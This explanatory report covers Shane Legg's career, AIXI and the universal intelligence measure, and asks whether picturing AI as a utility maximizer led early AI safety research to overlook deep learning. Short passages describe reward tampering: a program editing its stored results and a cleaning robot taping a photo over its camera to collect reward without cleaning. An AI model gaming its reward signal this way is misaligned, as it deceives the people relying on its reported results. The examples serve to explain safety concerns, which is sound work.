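# Universal intelligence, AIXI and the founding of DeepMind: did the utility-maximizer frame keep AI safety from deep learning?

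## Who is Shane Legg, and what is the dispute about utility maximizers?

Shane Legg is a computer scientist from New Zealand who co-founded DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014 and that is now part of Google DeepMind. His doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), builds on AIXI, an ideal agent that his supervisor Marcus Hutter had defined about a decade earlier and that no real computer can run. The thesis also contains a definition of intelligence, called universal intelligence, that Legg and Hutter had developed in papers between 2005 and 2007. Roughly, it measures an agent's intelligence by how much reward the agent can collect across all computable environments (every setting that a computer program could generate), with more weight given to simpler environments.

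Legg also thought such machines would be dangerous. He ended a public talk in London on 31 October 2009 with a slide about the early 2020s titled "the Halloween Scenario" (Wood 2009, *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*). In 2011 he told an interviewer that AI was his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind. He expected neural networks to be a central part of the first general AI, though many people interested in AI risk were then suspicious of them.

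That combination is relevant to a dispute about the history of AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from doing harm. Some people think the field's founders missed the rise of neural networks because they pictured advanced AI as a utility maximizer, an agent that assigns each outcome a fixed score and picks the action with the highest expected score.

### From Auckland to DeepMind

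The dates below come from a 2023 profile in TIME, the Wikipedia article *Shane Legg* and Legg's thesis. The sale price comes from Observer's *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1996 | Legg takes a master's degree at the University of Auckland with a thesis called *Solomonoff Induction* (its listed publication date is March 1997) |
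| Before 2003 | He works as a software engineer, for a time at Webmind, a start-up that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel founded |
| 2002 | He proposes the phrase "artificial general intelligence", unaware that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997 |
| 2003 | He starts a doctorate at IDSIA, a research institute in Switzerland |
| 17 June 2008 | The University of Lugano accepts his thesis |
| 2009 | As a postdoctoral researcher at University College London he meets Demis Hassabis |
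| 2010 | Legg, Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman found DeepMind |
| 2014 | Google buys the company for £400 million |

Legg went back to university because of a forecast about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine able to do roughly the range of cognitive tasks that people can do. He told TIME that he read Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* while working as a programmer, concluded that there was a 50 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028, and took the forecast seriously enough to learn more about AI.

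His blog gives a slightly different history. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a post of 7 December, Legg (2009) wrote that he had been predicting 2025 for ten years. He arrived at 2028 when he tried to write his beliefs down as a probability distribution. The most likely year was still about 2025, but the probability he gave to the 2030s raised the average to 2028, and his 90 per cent range ran from 2018 to 2036. Whichever version is right, his estimate has barely changed since. In September 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that he was still "comfortable" with even odds on a "minimal" AGI by 2028, and that it was premature to say that AGI had arrived, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

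The master's thesis had dealt with pure prediction. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised a way to forecast any sequence that follows a computable pattern. His method, now called Solomonoff induction, takes every program that could have produced the data so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and combines their forecasts of what comes next. It covers only cases where the forecast doesn't affect what is being forecast, and Legg uses the movement of the planets as his example. A chess player's moves, however, change what happens afterwards. In the late 1990s Hutter created AIXI by adding decision theory to Solomonoff's method, so that it would choose actions as well as predict.

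IDSIA, the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence Research, is a not-for-profit institute near Lugano that two Swiss universities run jointly. Hutter supervised Legg, and Jürgen Schmidhuber of IDSIA was co-advisor, according to the university's notice of the defence, USI's *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008). Legg wrote that AIXI had caught the imagination of the small community interested in general AI, but that few academics knew of it. He thanked the Swiss National Science Foundation for funding research so speculative that many funders would have turned it down. Eleven years later, Legg recruited Hutter to DeepMind.

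The one organisation outside academia that did pay attention was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which had formed around the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on the risks of AI. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The thesis describes it as perhaps the premier organisation working on the safe development of powerful AI. Legg noted that Yudkowsky's papers had not yet appeared in mainstream peer-reviewed journals, but that the Institute listed a paper by Hutter among its core readings and that Nick Hay, a doctoral student associated with it, was examining whether AIXI could be used to study the safety of intelligent machines. After his doctorate, Legg won the $10,000 Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence Prize, according to the speaker's note by estropico (2009) in *Machine super intelligence*. Readers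 of LessWrong, the discussion site that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays, also studied Legg's work. A 2011 post, *Solomonoff Induction, by Shane Legg*, recommended his text on the subject for its technical detail. Legg and the Institute therefore knew each other's work and had access to the same mathematics.

Legg is now Chief AGI Scientist at Google DeepMind and leads its technical AGI safety teams, according to Observer. In September 2026 he also became a director and the managing editor of the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reported that the institute's launch essay lists loss of control over self-improving systems among its concerns.

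### Agents, rewards and networks

The argument over utility maximizers uses a handful of technical words, and a game of noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is enough to explain them.

When a computer program plays the game against a child, the program is the agent, which observes and acts. The board, the rules and the child make up the environment. Each turn, the agent makes a move, and the environment returns an observation (how the board looks after the child's reply) and a reward, which is a number. The reward might be 1 for a win, ½ for a draw, and 0 for a loss or for any turn before the end of the game. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can. Legg describes every problem in this form, as a sequence of actions, observations and rewards that can continue indefinitely, and he considers it general enough to fit seemingly any task with a goal.

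A utility maximizer chooses the move with the highest expected value. Suppose the program can play one of two squares, and a win is worth 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. Against this child, the corner leads to a win in 50 games out of 100, a draw in 30 and a loss in 20. The centre leads to a win in 40 and a draw in 60. The expected value of the corner is 0.50 + 0.15 = 0.65, and that of the centre is 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70, so the program plays the centre. If draws were worth nothing, the corner would have an expected value of 0.50 and the centre 0.40, so the program would play the corner. A change in scoring can therefore change the program's behaviour even when the probabilities stay the same, which is why people who worry about maximizers worry so much about getting the scoring right.

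In this game, reward and utility are equivalent, but they can differ. Reward is a signal the agent receives from outside, while a utility function scores the outcomes themselves. A program that could edit the file where the results are stored could give itself a row of 1s without winning any games. It would receive a lot of reward but score zero on a utility function that counts real wins.

A program that follows this rule for choosing moves can be built in different ways. A programmer could write the calculation by hand, or she could use a neural network, which is a large set of simple arithmetic units, loosely modelled on brain cells, with a number (a weight) on each connection between them. The network takes in nine numbers describing the squares and uses the weights to calculate nine scores, one for each possible move. The weights start out random, so the program plays badly at first.

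Training improves it by small changes. *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* explains the idea with this same game. There, training starts from a random strategy, plays it against a copy of itself, alters a few moves at random until an altered version beats the old one, and repeats. Deep learning works in broadly the same way on networks with many layers, but uses calculus instead of blind guessing to find which way to nudge each weight. When reward earned by trial and error guides the changes, the method is called reinforcement learning. DeepMind made its name by combining the two in a program that learnt seven Atari video games with no instructions beforehand.

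A hand-written maximizer and a trained network may play identical games but look quite different inside. The hand-written program has a line that makes a win worth 1, which a programmer can find and change. The network has only its weights, and nobody can point to the place where it stores what a win is worth, if there is such a place. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Another argument against maximizer centric alignment* distinguishes the claim that powerful agents will behave approximately as if they maximized expected utility from the claim that an AGI will contain an explicit utility function as soon as it is switched on. The first claim could be true of a neural network even if the second is false.

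None of this is alarming when the agent is only playing tic-tac-toe against a child. Existential risk, meaning a danger that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, arises when the agent acts in the wider world and is better than people at achieving its goals there. The agent then gives no weight to anything its scoring leaves out, which might include much that people need.

### The dispute

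In this report, the utility-maximizer frame is the habit of reasoning about advanced AI as if it were a utility maximizer, whatever it is made of. The frame spread in the 2000s. According to *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of work on AI and existential safety, writers on the subject moved in that decade from loose futurism to decision theory and Bayesian reasoning. AI research more broadly, by the same account, was also coming to model its systems as rational agents that maximize expected value. The history presents Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as the two leading figures of the period.

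Critics of early AI safety research argue that the utility-maximizer frame misdirected it. In their account, someone who pictures advanced AI as a maximizer will want to know what it should maximize and how to prove that it will keep to that goal. A neural network has no obvious place to write the goal down and offers very little to prove theorems about, so it looks like a bad way to build a safe AGI, and perhaps an unlikely way to build one at all. Safety researchers therefore work on the mathematics of idealised agents while other people build the networks, and they have little to contribute when deep learning takes over the field. The Singularity Institute fits at least the outline of this account, since its research was mostly abstract theory and Yudkowsky was writing scornfully about neural networks in 2008.

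Legg looks like a counterexample because few people were more steeped in the utility-maximizer frame, yet he took deep learning seriously. His definition of intelligence counts only expected reward, and AIXI is about as pure a maximizer as anybody has written down. He also shared the Institute's fear. In his December 2009 blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he guessed that within ten years deep belief networks (an early kind of deep learning) and a few related methods would be good enough to play roughly the role in an AGI that the cortex plays in a brain, alongside a reinforcement learning system. The following year he co-founded DeepMind, which went on to combine deep learning with reinforcement learning.

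How much this proves depends on what the critics are claiming. One clear exception would refute the claim that the frame blinds everyone who adopts it, but one man's career can't settle whether it makes people less likely to take neural networks seriously. It is also unclear what led Legg to bet on neural networks. In his June 2008 thesis he mentioned them in passing, in a list of techniques that might suddenly advance with the right theoretical insight, and he declined to estimate the odds for any of them. His confident forecast came eighteen months later, after a year in which, by his own account, he had encountered far more neuroscience than ever before. He may have come to neural networks because of AIXI, in spite of it, or independently of it, and each possibility has different consequences for the critics' case.

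## How does universal intelligence define and measure intelligence?

Hutter developed AIXI before he and Legg defined universal intelligence. His early work on AIXI included a way of ranking agents, with AIXI at the top, and he and Legg later turned the ranking into a numerical score. They wanted the score to match what people already mean by intelligence, so Legg and Hutter (2007) began *Universal Intelligence* with definitions from psychologists and AI researchers. The definition also had a practical purpose. Legg and Veness (2011) argued in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that researchers could not reliably measure progress towards generally intelligent machines without a precise definition of intelligence.

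### The informal definition

Psychologists have defined intelligence in dozens of ways. Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test in 1905, identified it with judgement and the ability to adapt to circumstances. W. V. Bingham defined it as an organism's ability to solve new problems, and Robert Sternberg as skill at getting whatever you want out of life in your society. Legg and Hutter thought most of these definitions shared the idea of an individual dealing with something outside itself. The individual can do well or badly, which implies a goal, and it has to learn because it doesn't know beforehand what it will meet. They condensed this into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

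Under this definition, an agent's intelligence depends only on its results. Ray Kurzweil, whose book had led Legg to return to university, defined intelligence as the best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. Legg and Hutter left resources out. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain. They also left out consciousness and understanding, except where these change how well an agent performs. The agent's internal workings don't matter either. A hand-written program and a neural network that behave identically are equally intelligent, so the definition gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

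A machine also needs some way of finding out what its goal is. Animal trainers use food because they can't explain a goal in words, and a tester can't assume that a machine understands language either. Legg and Hutter therefore used the loop of actions, observations and rewards from reinforcement learning. The agent always tries to collect reward, but the environment determines what earns it, so in a broader sense the agent's goal can be anything.

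Legg and Hutter give the example of a game with two coins. Each turn the player guesses whether the coins will show 0, 1 or 2 heads, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins the best guess is always 1, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good player notices after a while and changes the guess. The tester can set the agent a different task by writing a different environment, without changing the agent.

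### Complexity and prediction

To turn the sentence into mathematics, Legg and Hutter had to replace "a wide range of environments" with a definite set. They chose every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. There are infinitely many of these, so equal positive weights would not add up to a finite number. The weights had to differ, and Legg and Hutter chose to give simpler environments more weight.

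Their reason was Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already depend on it. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k from 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. Both answers fit the data, so people who answer 10 are relying on simplicity, and 10 is the answer scored as correct.

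The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), measures how simple x is. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x on a chosen reference machine. The reference machine is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and choosing one is much like choosing a programming language. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A long random string has no pattern that would make a shorter program possible, so its shortest program is about as long as the string.

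An environment with a complexity of K bits gets a weight of 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves the weight. A 10-bit environment gets 1/1,024, and an 11-bit environment gets 1/2,048. K is incomputable, meaning no program can work it out for every object, so neither AIXI nor the score can be computed exactly as defined.

Solomonoff induction uses the same kind of weights to make predictions, giving a program of length ℓ the weight 2^(−ℓ). If M(x) is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x, the probability that the next symbol is b is M(xb) / M(x). Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, connects this method to Epicurus's maxim that one should keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence and Ockham's maxim that one should prefer the simplest.

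Suppose a program that counts up in twos takes 20 bits and the program for the longer formula takes 50. Both fit 2, 4, 6, 8, but the shorter program has 2³⁰ (about a billion) times as much weight, so the method predicts 10 with great confidence. If the next number were 58 instead, the shorter program would be ruled out and the longer one would gain much of the weight.

This works very well for pure prediction. As Leike and Hutter (2015) recall in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, when a binary sequence follows a deterministic computable rule, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. Using a different reference machine changes the number of mistakes by at most a constant.

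### How AIXI chooses an action

Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* used Solomonoff induction to supply the probabilities that decision theory takes as given. In the rule below, a is an action, and e is the observation and reward r that the agent receives in return. The current step is t, and the agent's last step is m.

aₜ = argmax_aₜ Σ_eₜ max_aₜ₊₁ Σ_eₜ₊₁ … max_aₘ Σ_eₘ (rₜ + … + rₘ) × ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

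It is easiest to read from right to left.

- ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) is the probability of a complete history. To get it, take every program that outputs e₁…eₘ when it receives the actions a₁…aₘ, and add up the programs' weights, 2^(−ℓ). The history includes everything the agent has already seen, so a program that contradicts its experience contributes nothing.
- (rₜ + … + rₘ) is the reward that the agent would collect from now until the end of its life if that history came about.
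- Each Σ adds up the possible responses from the environment, with likelier responses counting for more.
- Each max picks the best action at a later step, given what the agent will have seen by then.
- The argmax at the front picks the action to take now.

AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore, because its rule for choosing actions already includes the value of finding something out. For example, an agent has two moves left and two levers. The left lever always gives a reward of 0.6. The agent's experience fits two programs of equal length. Under one, the right lever always gives 1, and under the other it always gives 0. With only one move left, the agent would pull the left lever, because 0.6 is more than the right lever's average of 0.5. With two moves left, pulling left twice yields 1.2. If the agent pulls right first, there is an even chance that it gets 1 and pulls right again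 for a total of 2, and an even chance that it gets 0, then switches to the left lever and finishes with 0.6. The average is 1.3, so AIXI tries the right lever first.

The order of the symbols matters. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) prints a version of the rule with the sum over environments in front of the later maximisations. An agent following that version would calculate as if it were going to learn which kind of right lever it faced before its second move, even if it hadn't pulled that lever. It would value pulling left first at 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 and pulling right first at 1.3, so it would pull the left lever and learn nothing.

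### Prediction and reward are separate parts

AIXI's rule has a predictive half, which is ξ, the weighted mixture of programs, and a reward half, which consists of the sum of rewards and the maximisations. This keeps beliefs about the world separate from preferences, so somebody could replace either half and keep the other.

Leike and Hutter describe a "twin sister" of AIXI that uses the same mixture of programs but picks the actions with the lowest expected reward. Its model of the world is as good as AIXI's, yet it gets the lowest possible score for universal intelligence. It is also just as hard to build, because replacing each reward r with 1 − r would turn it into a reward maximizer. The score therefore measures competence only in agents that pursue the reward they are given, and a very capable machine with some other goal could score badly.

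A person can also accept one half of the theory without the other. Someone persuaded by the predictive half might conclude that general intelligence mostly consists of finding short descriptions of data, and look for any technique that does this well. The reward half makes AIXI a utility maximizer, and critics who blame the utility-maximizer frame have this half in mind.

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), cites work showing that the predictor could in principle account for most of AIXI's capability. Hutter and Legg are two of its fourteen authors. On this view, training a large network to predict internet text is a limited approximation of Solomonoff's method, and planning is added to it. Genewein and colleagues call the argument incomplete and add that AIXI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

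### The score

The formula for universal intelligence combines the weights 2^(−K) with expected reward:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. The sum is over all computable environments, and Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

The total reward needs a limit, because an agent that runs forever could otherwise collect an infinite amount. This is usually done by discounting later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts as about 0.42 if it comes ten steps from now and about 0.004 if it comes a hundred steps from now. But the choice of discount factor can decide which agent scores higher. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 on every turn, while another earns 0.2 a turn for 80 turns as it explores and 1.0 a turn afterwards. After 100 turns the totals are 90 and 36. After 1,000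 turns they are 900 and 936. Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition that didn't require choosing a discount factor, so they admitted only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1.

Legg and Hutter then checked whether the score ranked some simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random does badly because it can't exploit even the most obvious pattern. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, also scores very low. It earns a high reward in the chess environment, but that environment is fairly complex and so has a small weight, and Deep Blue is useless in all the others. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations scores higher than Deep Blue, because it can make some progress in almost every environment.

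Legg and Hutter improved this learner in stages, and the score rose with each improvement. In one environment, the agent earns a reward only when its action differs from its previous one. The crude learner doesn't record its previous action, so it misses this pattern, but an agent with a slightly longer memory finds it. Another environment contains a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward each turn. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down afterwards earns sixteen times the resting reward. (The rewards shrink over time to keep the total below 1.) An agent that looks only one step ahead mostly stays at the bottom, while one that looks two steps ahead climbs.

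AIXI scores highest almost by definition, because it maximises expected reward under the same weights that the measure uses. Legg and Hutter were unsure how humans would rank. People would find the patterns in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for human senses, and some learning algorithms might do better across the full range of environments.

### A toy case

An example with three made-up environments shows how the weights work. The shortest descriptions of A, B and C are 2, 4 and 7 bits long. A generalist earns 0.6 in each environment, while a specialist earns 1.0 in C and nothing in A or B.

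| Environment | Length | Weight | Generalist | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0.150 | 0 |
| B | 4 bits | 1/16 = 0.0625 | 0.0375 | 0 |
| C | 7 bits | 1/128 ≈ 0.0078 | 0.0047 | 0.0078 |
| Score | | | about 0.192 | about 0.008 |

The generalist scores about 25 times as much as the specialist, although the specialist is perfect at C and the generalist isn't perfect at anything.

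However, the lengths depend on the reference machine, just as a task can be a built-in command in one programming language and a long routine in another. On a different machine, A might take 7 bits, B 4 and C 2. The generalist still scores 0.192, because it earns the same reward in every environment. The specialist now scores 1.0 × 1/4 = 0.25 and ranks higher, though neither agent has changed.

The choice of universal machine makes little difference to the Kolmogorov complexity of a long file, but it can substantially change a universal intelligence score. Any universal machine can imitate any other if it first reads a translation program, so switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description. Five extra bits are negligible for a file of a million bits, but they divide the weight of an environment that took 2 bits by 32. This affects the score because environments with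 short descriptions dominate it.

### Which reference machine?

Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of reference machine could change how agents ranked. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple, and they admitted that nobody had found an elegant way to pick one. Eight years later, Hutter and Jan Leike, another researcher in the AIXI tradition, showed that the problem was much worse than expected.

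In Leike and Hutter's simplest example, one particular first action leads to a reward of 1 forever and every other first action leads to 0 forever. They show that some reference machine gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the total weight. On that machine, every agent scores either more than 0.999 or less than 0.001, depending on its first action. If we choose a rewarded action that an ordinary AIXI doesn't take, AIXI ranks among the least intelligent agents.

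AIXI itself can also perform badly if it is built on a bad machine. Leike and Hutter show how to construct a "dogmatic prior" for any computable rule of behaviour. This set of weights makes it very probable that the world is normal as long as the agent follows the rule, but gives no reward ever again once the agent breaks it. An agent that obeys never sees evidence against this hypothesis, because its experience matches what the hypothesis predicts. It therefore keeps obeying unless the rewards for obedience fall close to zero. If the rule is to predict every third bit of a sequence correctly and get the others wrong, AIXI will do that, and will perform worse than someone tossing a coin. With suitable weights, any computable behaviour, including doing nothing, scores close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

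Prediction doesn't have this problem. A forecaster sees the next symbol whatever it forecast, so bad initial weights cause only a limited number of mistakes. But an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. If its initial weights deter it from trying something, it may never find out that the weights were wrong. For this reason, AIXI can't have a guarantee like the one for Solomonoff induction, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also concludes.

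It may well be that these machines are contrived and a natural machine would behave better, but nobody has managed to define "natural". Markus Müller tried to rank universal machines by how easily they imitate one another, and found that the calculation has no stable answer. Allowing only machines that are a short translation away from some standard machine still requires choosing the standard machine, and it would not exclude all the contrived ones. By Leike and Hutter's figures, a machine can enforce a dogma until expected reward falls below 0.001 and still need only about 10 extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs.

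Extra exploration is another remedy. Tor Lattimore designed an agent that sometimes explores even when it calculates that it shouldn't, and its average performance eventually approaches the best possible whichever reference machine it started from. But it has to try actions that the evidence suggests would be disastrous, and it can meet the standard by falling into a trap where its actions make no difference. Exploration also changes only the agent, so the score still depends on the reference machine.

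Genewein and colleagues now concede that the choice of reference machine may matter in practice. They suggest collecting as much data as possible from sources people care about and training an approximate predictor on it. That would be a sensible way to build something useful, but it gives up neutrality, because human interests then replace the reference machine. The reference machine is a parameter, although Hutter originally called AIXI "parameterless", and the toy case shows that it can determine which agent wins.

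### Does simplicity deserve so much weight?

Even if everyone agreed on a machine, the simplest environments would determine most of the score. In the first version of the toy case, environment A alone supplies 78 per cent of the generalist's total. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on the rest. An agent could therefore perform very badly in almost all environments and still rank as very intelligent.

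Legg and Hutter defend the weighting with a story. A stranger lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" You get the note only if you answer yes. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent person is answering yes every time. Unknown to you, he will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. A dim person who hasn't spotted the pattern might say no and survive by luck. Legg and Hutter conclude that a test of intelligence should reward good use of Occam's razor on average, even though it sometimes leads to failure.

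This supports some preference for simple explanations, but it doesn't show that each extra bit should halve an environment's importance. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to define intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the formula. A related complaint is that most computable environments have nothing to do with human life. Genewein and colleagues reply that one could restrict the set to tasks of current and future human interest. Excluding all other environments would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees, so they prefer to shift the weights, for example by changing the reference machine. Leike and Hutter exposed the freedom to choose this machine as a defect, but it becomes useful once somebody has decided which tasks matter.

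Some critics have inferred from the "no free lunch" theorem that universal intelligence is impossible, but Legg and Hutter point out that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure. The theorem shows that no method beats any other when one averages over all possible problems equally, and their measure gives some problems more weight than others.

### Reward from outside and utility over the world

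Legg and Hutter express every goal as a stream of numbers. This seems a narrow idea of wanting something, but they answer that the numbers can represent success at anything, which is a fair reply about the choice of task. A harder problem is that the numbers can be high when the agent hasn't succeeded, as with the noughts-and-crosses program that could edit its own results.

Suppose a cleaning robot receives a reward of 1 whenever its camera shows a clean floor. If it scrubs, the floor ends up clean nine times out of ten. If it tapes a photograph of a clean floor over the lens, the camera always shows a clean floor, but the real floor stays dirty. An agent that maximises reward compares 0.9 with 1 and tapes up the photograph. An agent with a utility function over states of the world, which gives 1 to a clean floor and 0 to a dirty one, compares 0.9 with 0 and scrubs. Both agents predict the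 same consequences for every action, including what the camera will show, and differ only in what they score.

A reward maximizer adds up the rewards r that it expects to receive. A maximizer of utility over world states multiplies the probability of each possible state s of the world by its utility U(s) and adds up the results. It can't observe s directly and has to infer it from its observations, but U depends on s and not on those observations, so the agent gains nothing by fooling its own camera.

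Legg and Hutter wrote that an agent with complete control of its rewards could give itself the maximum forever, and compared this to a person taking drugs. They thought a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that observes the state of the environment and assigns rewards, but for a definition they were content to treat this system as part of the environment. Later researchers in the AIXI tradition studied agents that tamper with their rewards.

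A utility function over world states is also hard to specify, because somebody has to define what counts as a clean floor inside the agent's model of the world. AIXI's model is a huge collection of programs that turn actions into observations and rewards, and no part of it is labelled "floor". Two programs might represent the floor in completely different ways, and many wouldn't represent it at all. Reward avoids the problem because the agent receives it as a number that needs no interpretation.

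An agent can also have a utility function over histories, meaning everything it has done and observed. Laurent Orseau designed agents of this kind that seek knowledge and so are drawn to whatever surprises them. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines a general class of utility functions, including Orseau's, for AIXI-like agents. AIXI is a utility maximizer of this kind too, because its utility is the total reward in its history. But that utility need not track what happens in the world outside AIXI's inputs.

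### An agent outside its own world

AIXI considers only computable environments, but AIXI itself is incomputable, so none of the environments it considers can contain an exact copy of it. It treats the world as separate from itself, sending actions to it and receiving observations and rewards from it. It cannot represent its own calculation as a process running on hardware in that world.

AIXI can arguably still foresee its own death, since a program in the mixture can stop producing output, which Leike and Hutter mention could be read as the end of the agent's life. But a real machine can be copied, slowed down or rewritten while it is still working, whereas AIXI's choices come from a formula that stays fixed whatever happens. The same problem arises when two AIXI agents meet, because each searches for a computable explanation of the other and no computable explanation is exactly right.

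Genewein and colleagues list this among the theory's shortcomings and cite *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which extends the theory to agents that are part of their environment and can reason about others like themselves. If the extension is sound, it fixes this problem in the theory of the ideal agent. The objection applies less to the score, because one can measure how well an agent performs without assuming that it understands its own place in the world.

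### Is performance the right thing to measure?

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, thought the emphasis on performance was itself a mistake. He argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) that a designer can make a system skilled at almost any task by building in knowledge or supplying enough training data. His example is a program that stores past situations and looks up the nearest match. Given unlimited data, it could master any video game, but it still couldn't handle anything new. OpenAI's system for the game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its release to the public, people who weren't champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

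Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns built-in knowledge and experience into new skills. Measuring it requires stating the range of tasks and allowing for how much the new tasks differ from what the system has already met. He also considers universal intelligence unsound as a goal. Human bodies can climb mountains and swim across lakes, but they would fail almost everywhere else in the universe, from the bottom of the ocean to the surface of Venus. He thinks human minds are specialised in the same way. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map but remarkably bad at finding the longest one.

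Part of this criticism doesn't apply to universal intelligence. An agent that learns slowly loses reward while it learns, which lowers its score, so Legg and Hutter could say that their measure tests how efficiently an agent uses data. Genewein and colleagues add that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so the fair comparison is with a network's design and training method together, with both AIXI and the network starting untrained. Anyone comparing AIXI with a trained network should first give AIXI the same data, so that the network has no advantage from experience.

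The universal measure doesn't penalise skill that comes from built-in knowledge. Leike and Hutter prove that an agent following a finite table of AIXI's choices can score as close to AIXI as you like, provided the table covers enough steps. Such an agent looks up its actions and learns nothing, so it has hardly any intelligence by Chollet's standard even though its universal intelligence score is nearly the maximum.

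Legg and Hutter had already accepted this kind of result. Critics of behavioural tests had imagined a machine that talked like a person by consulting a gigantic table, and Legg and Hutter replied that they didn't care how a machine worked if it could solve a huge range of problems. Performance is the better measure for someone who fears what a machine might do, because a table that could outplan people in every situation would be as dangerous as a fast learner. Chollet's definition is more useful to someone deciding which research to pursue. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a test built around one class of abstract puzzles, such as Chollet's own ARC benchmark, may only measure aptitude for those puzzles. There is also no general method for filling in a table of AIXI's choices, because AIXI is incomputable.

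## Could AIXI be turned into a working program?

AIXI's rule combines prediction with planning. No computer can carry out the prediction as AIXI defines it, and the planning is feasible only in tiny problems.

To predict, AIXI adds up the weights of all the programs that fit its experience. There are infinitely many programs, and some run forever without producing another symbol. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify these programs in advance, so someone who has waited a year for a program's next output can't tell whether to keep waiting. A computer can still work towards the total by running every program of up to 20 bits for a thousand steps, then every program of up to 30 bits for a million steps, and so on. As it does, the total weight of the programs known to fit the data can only rise. Genewein and colleagues note that such algorithms approximate AIXI from below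 and improve with more computing time. However, nobody can tell at any stage how much weight is still missing.

Planning would be a problem even if the agent had a perfect model of the world. Suppose it has four possible moves, and each can lead to any of 65,536 observations. It would have to consider 262,144 cases to look one turn ahead, and about 5 × 10²¹ to look four turns ahead.

### Limits on any computable predictor

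By 2008 several researchers had tried to turn Solomonoff's and Hutter's theories into practical methods, but Legg called every result "a mere shadow" of the theory behind it. In chapter 5 of his thesis he tried to find out whether more ingenuity could produce better methods or whether mathematics ruled them out. He had published the core of the chapter in 2006 as *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, and he later described writing up the proofs as a turning point in his doctorate.

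Legg made the task as easy as he could. A predictor reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses the next bit. It has unlimited time, memory and data, and it counts as having learnt a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Under these rules a simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, a program that looks for a repeating block will learn any sequence that ends up repeating, even if the block is a billion random bits.

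However, no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. Given any predictor, a second program can run it and output the opposite of each guess. Suppose the predictor guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 in a tie. It starts with 0, so the second program outputs 1. It then guesses 1, so the program outputs 0. That makes a tie, so it guesses 0 and the program outputs 1. The sequence is the simple pattern 101010…, yet the predictor gets every bit wrong. Giving probabilities instead of definite guesses doesn't help much, because the second program can output the less likely bit, and the predictor then does no better than a coin toss. Solomonoff induction avoids this problem only because no program can run it, so no program can generate the sequence that would defeat it.

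The same construction shows that powerful predictors have to be complex. Suppose the instructions for reversing a predictor's guesses take 20 bits. A 500-bit predictor then fails on some sequence with a Kolmogorov complexity of at most 520 bits, because the predictor and the reversing instructions together generate that sequence. So a predictor that learns every sequence with a complexity of up to 1,000 bits must take more than 980 bits to describe.

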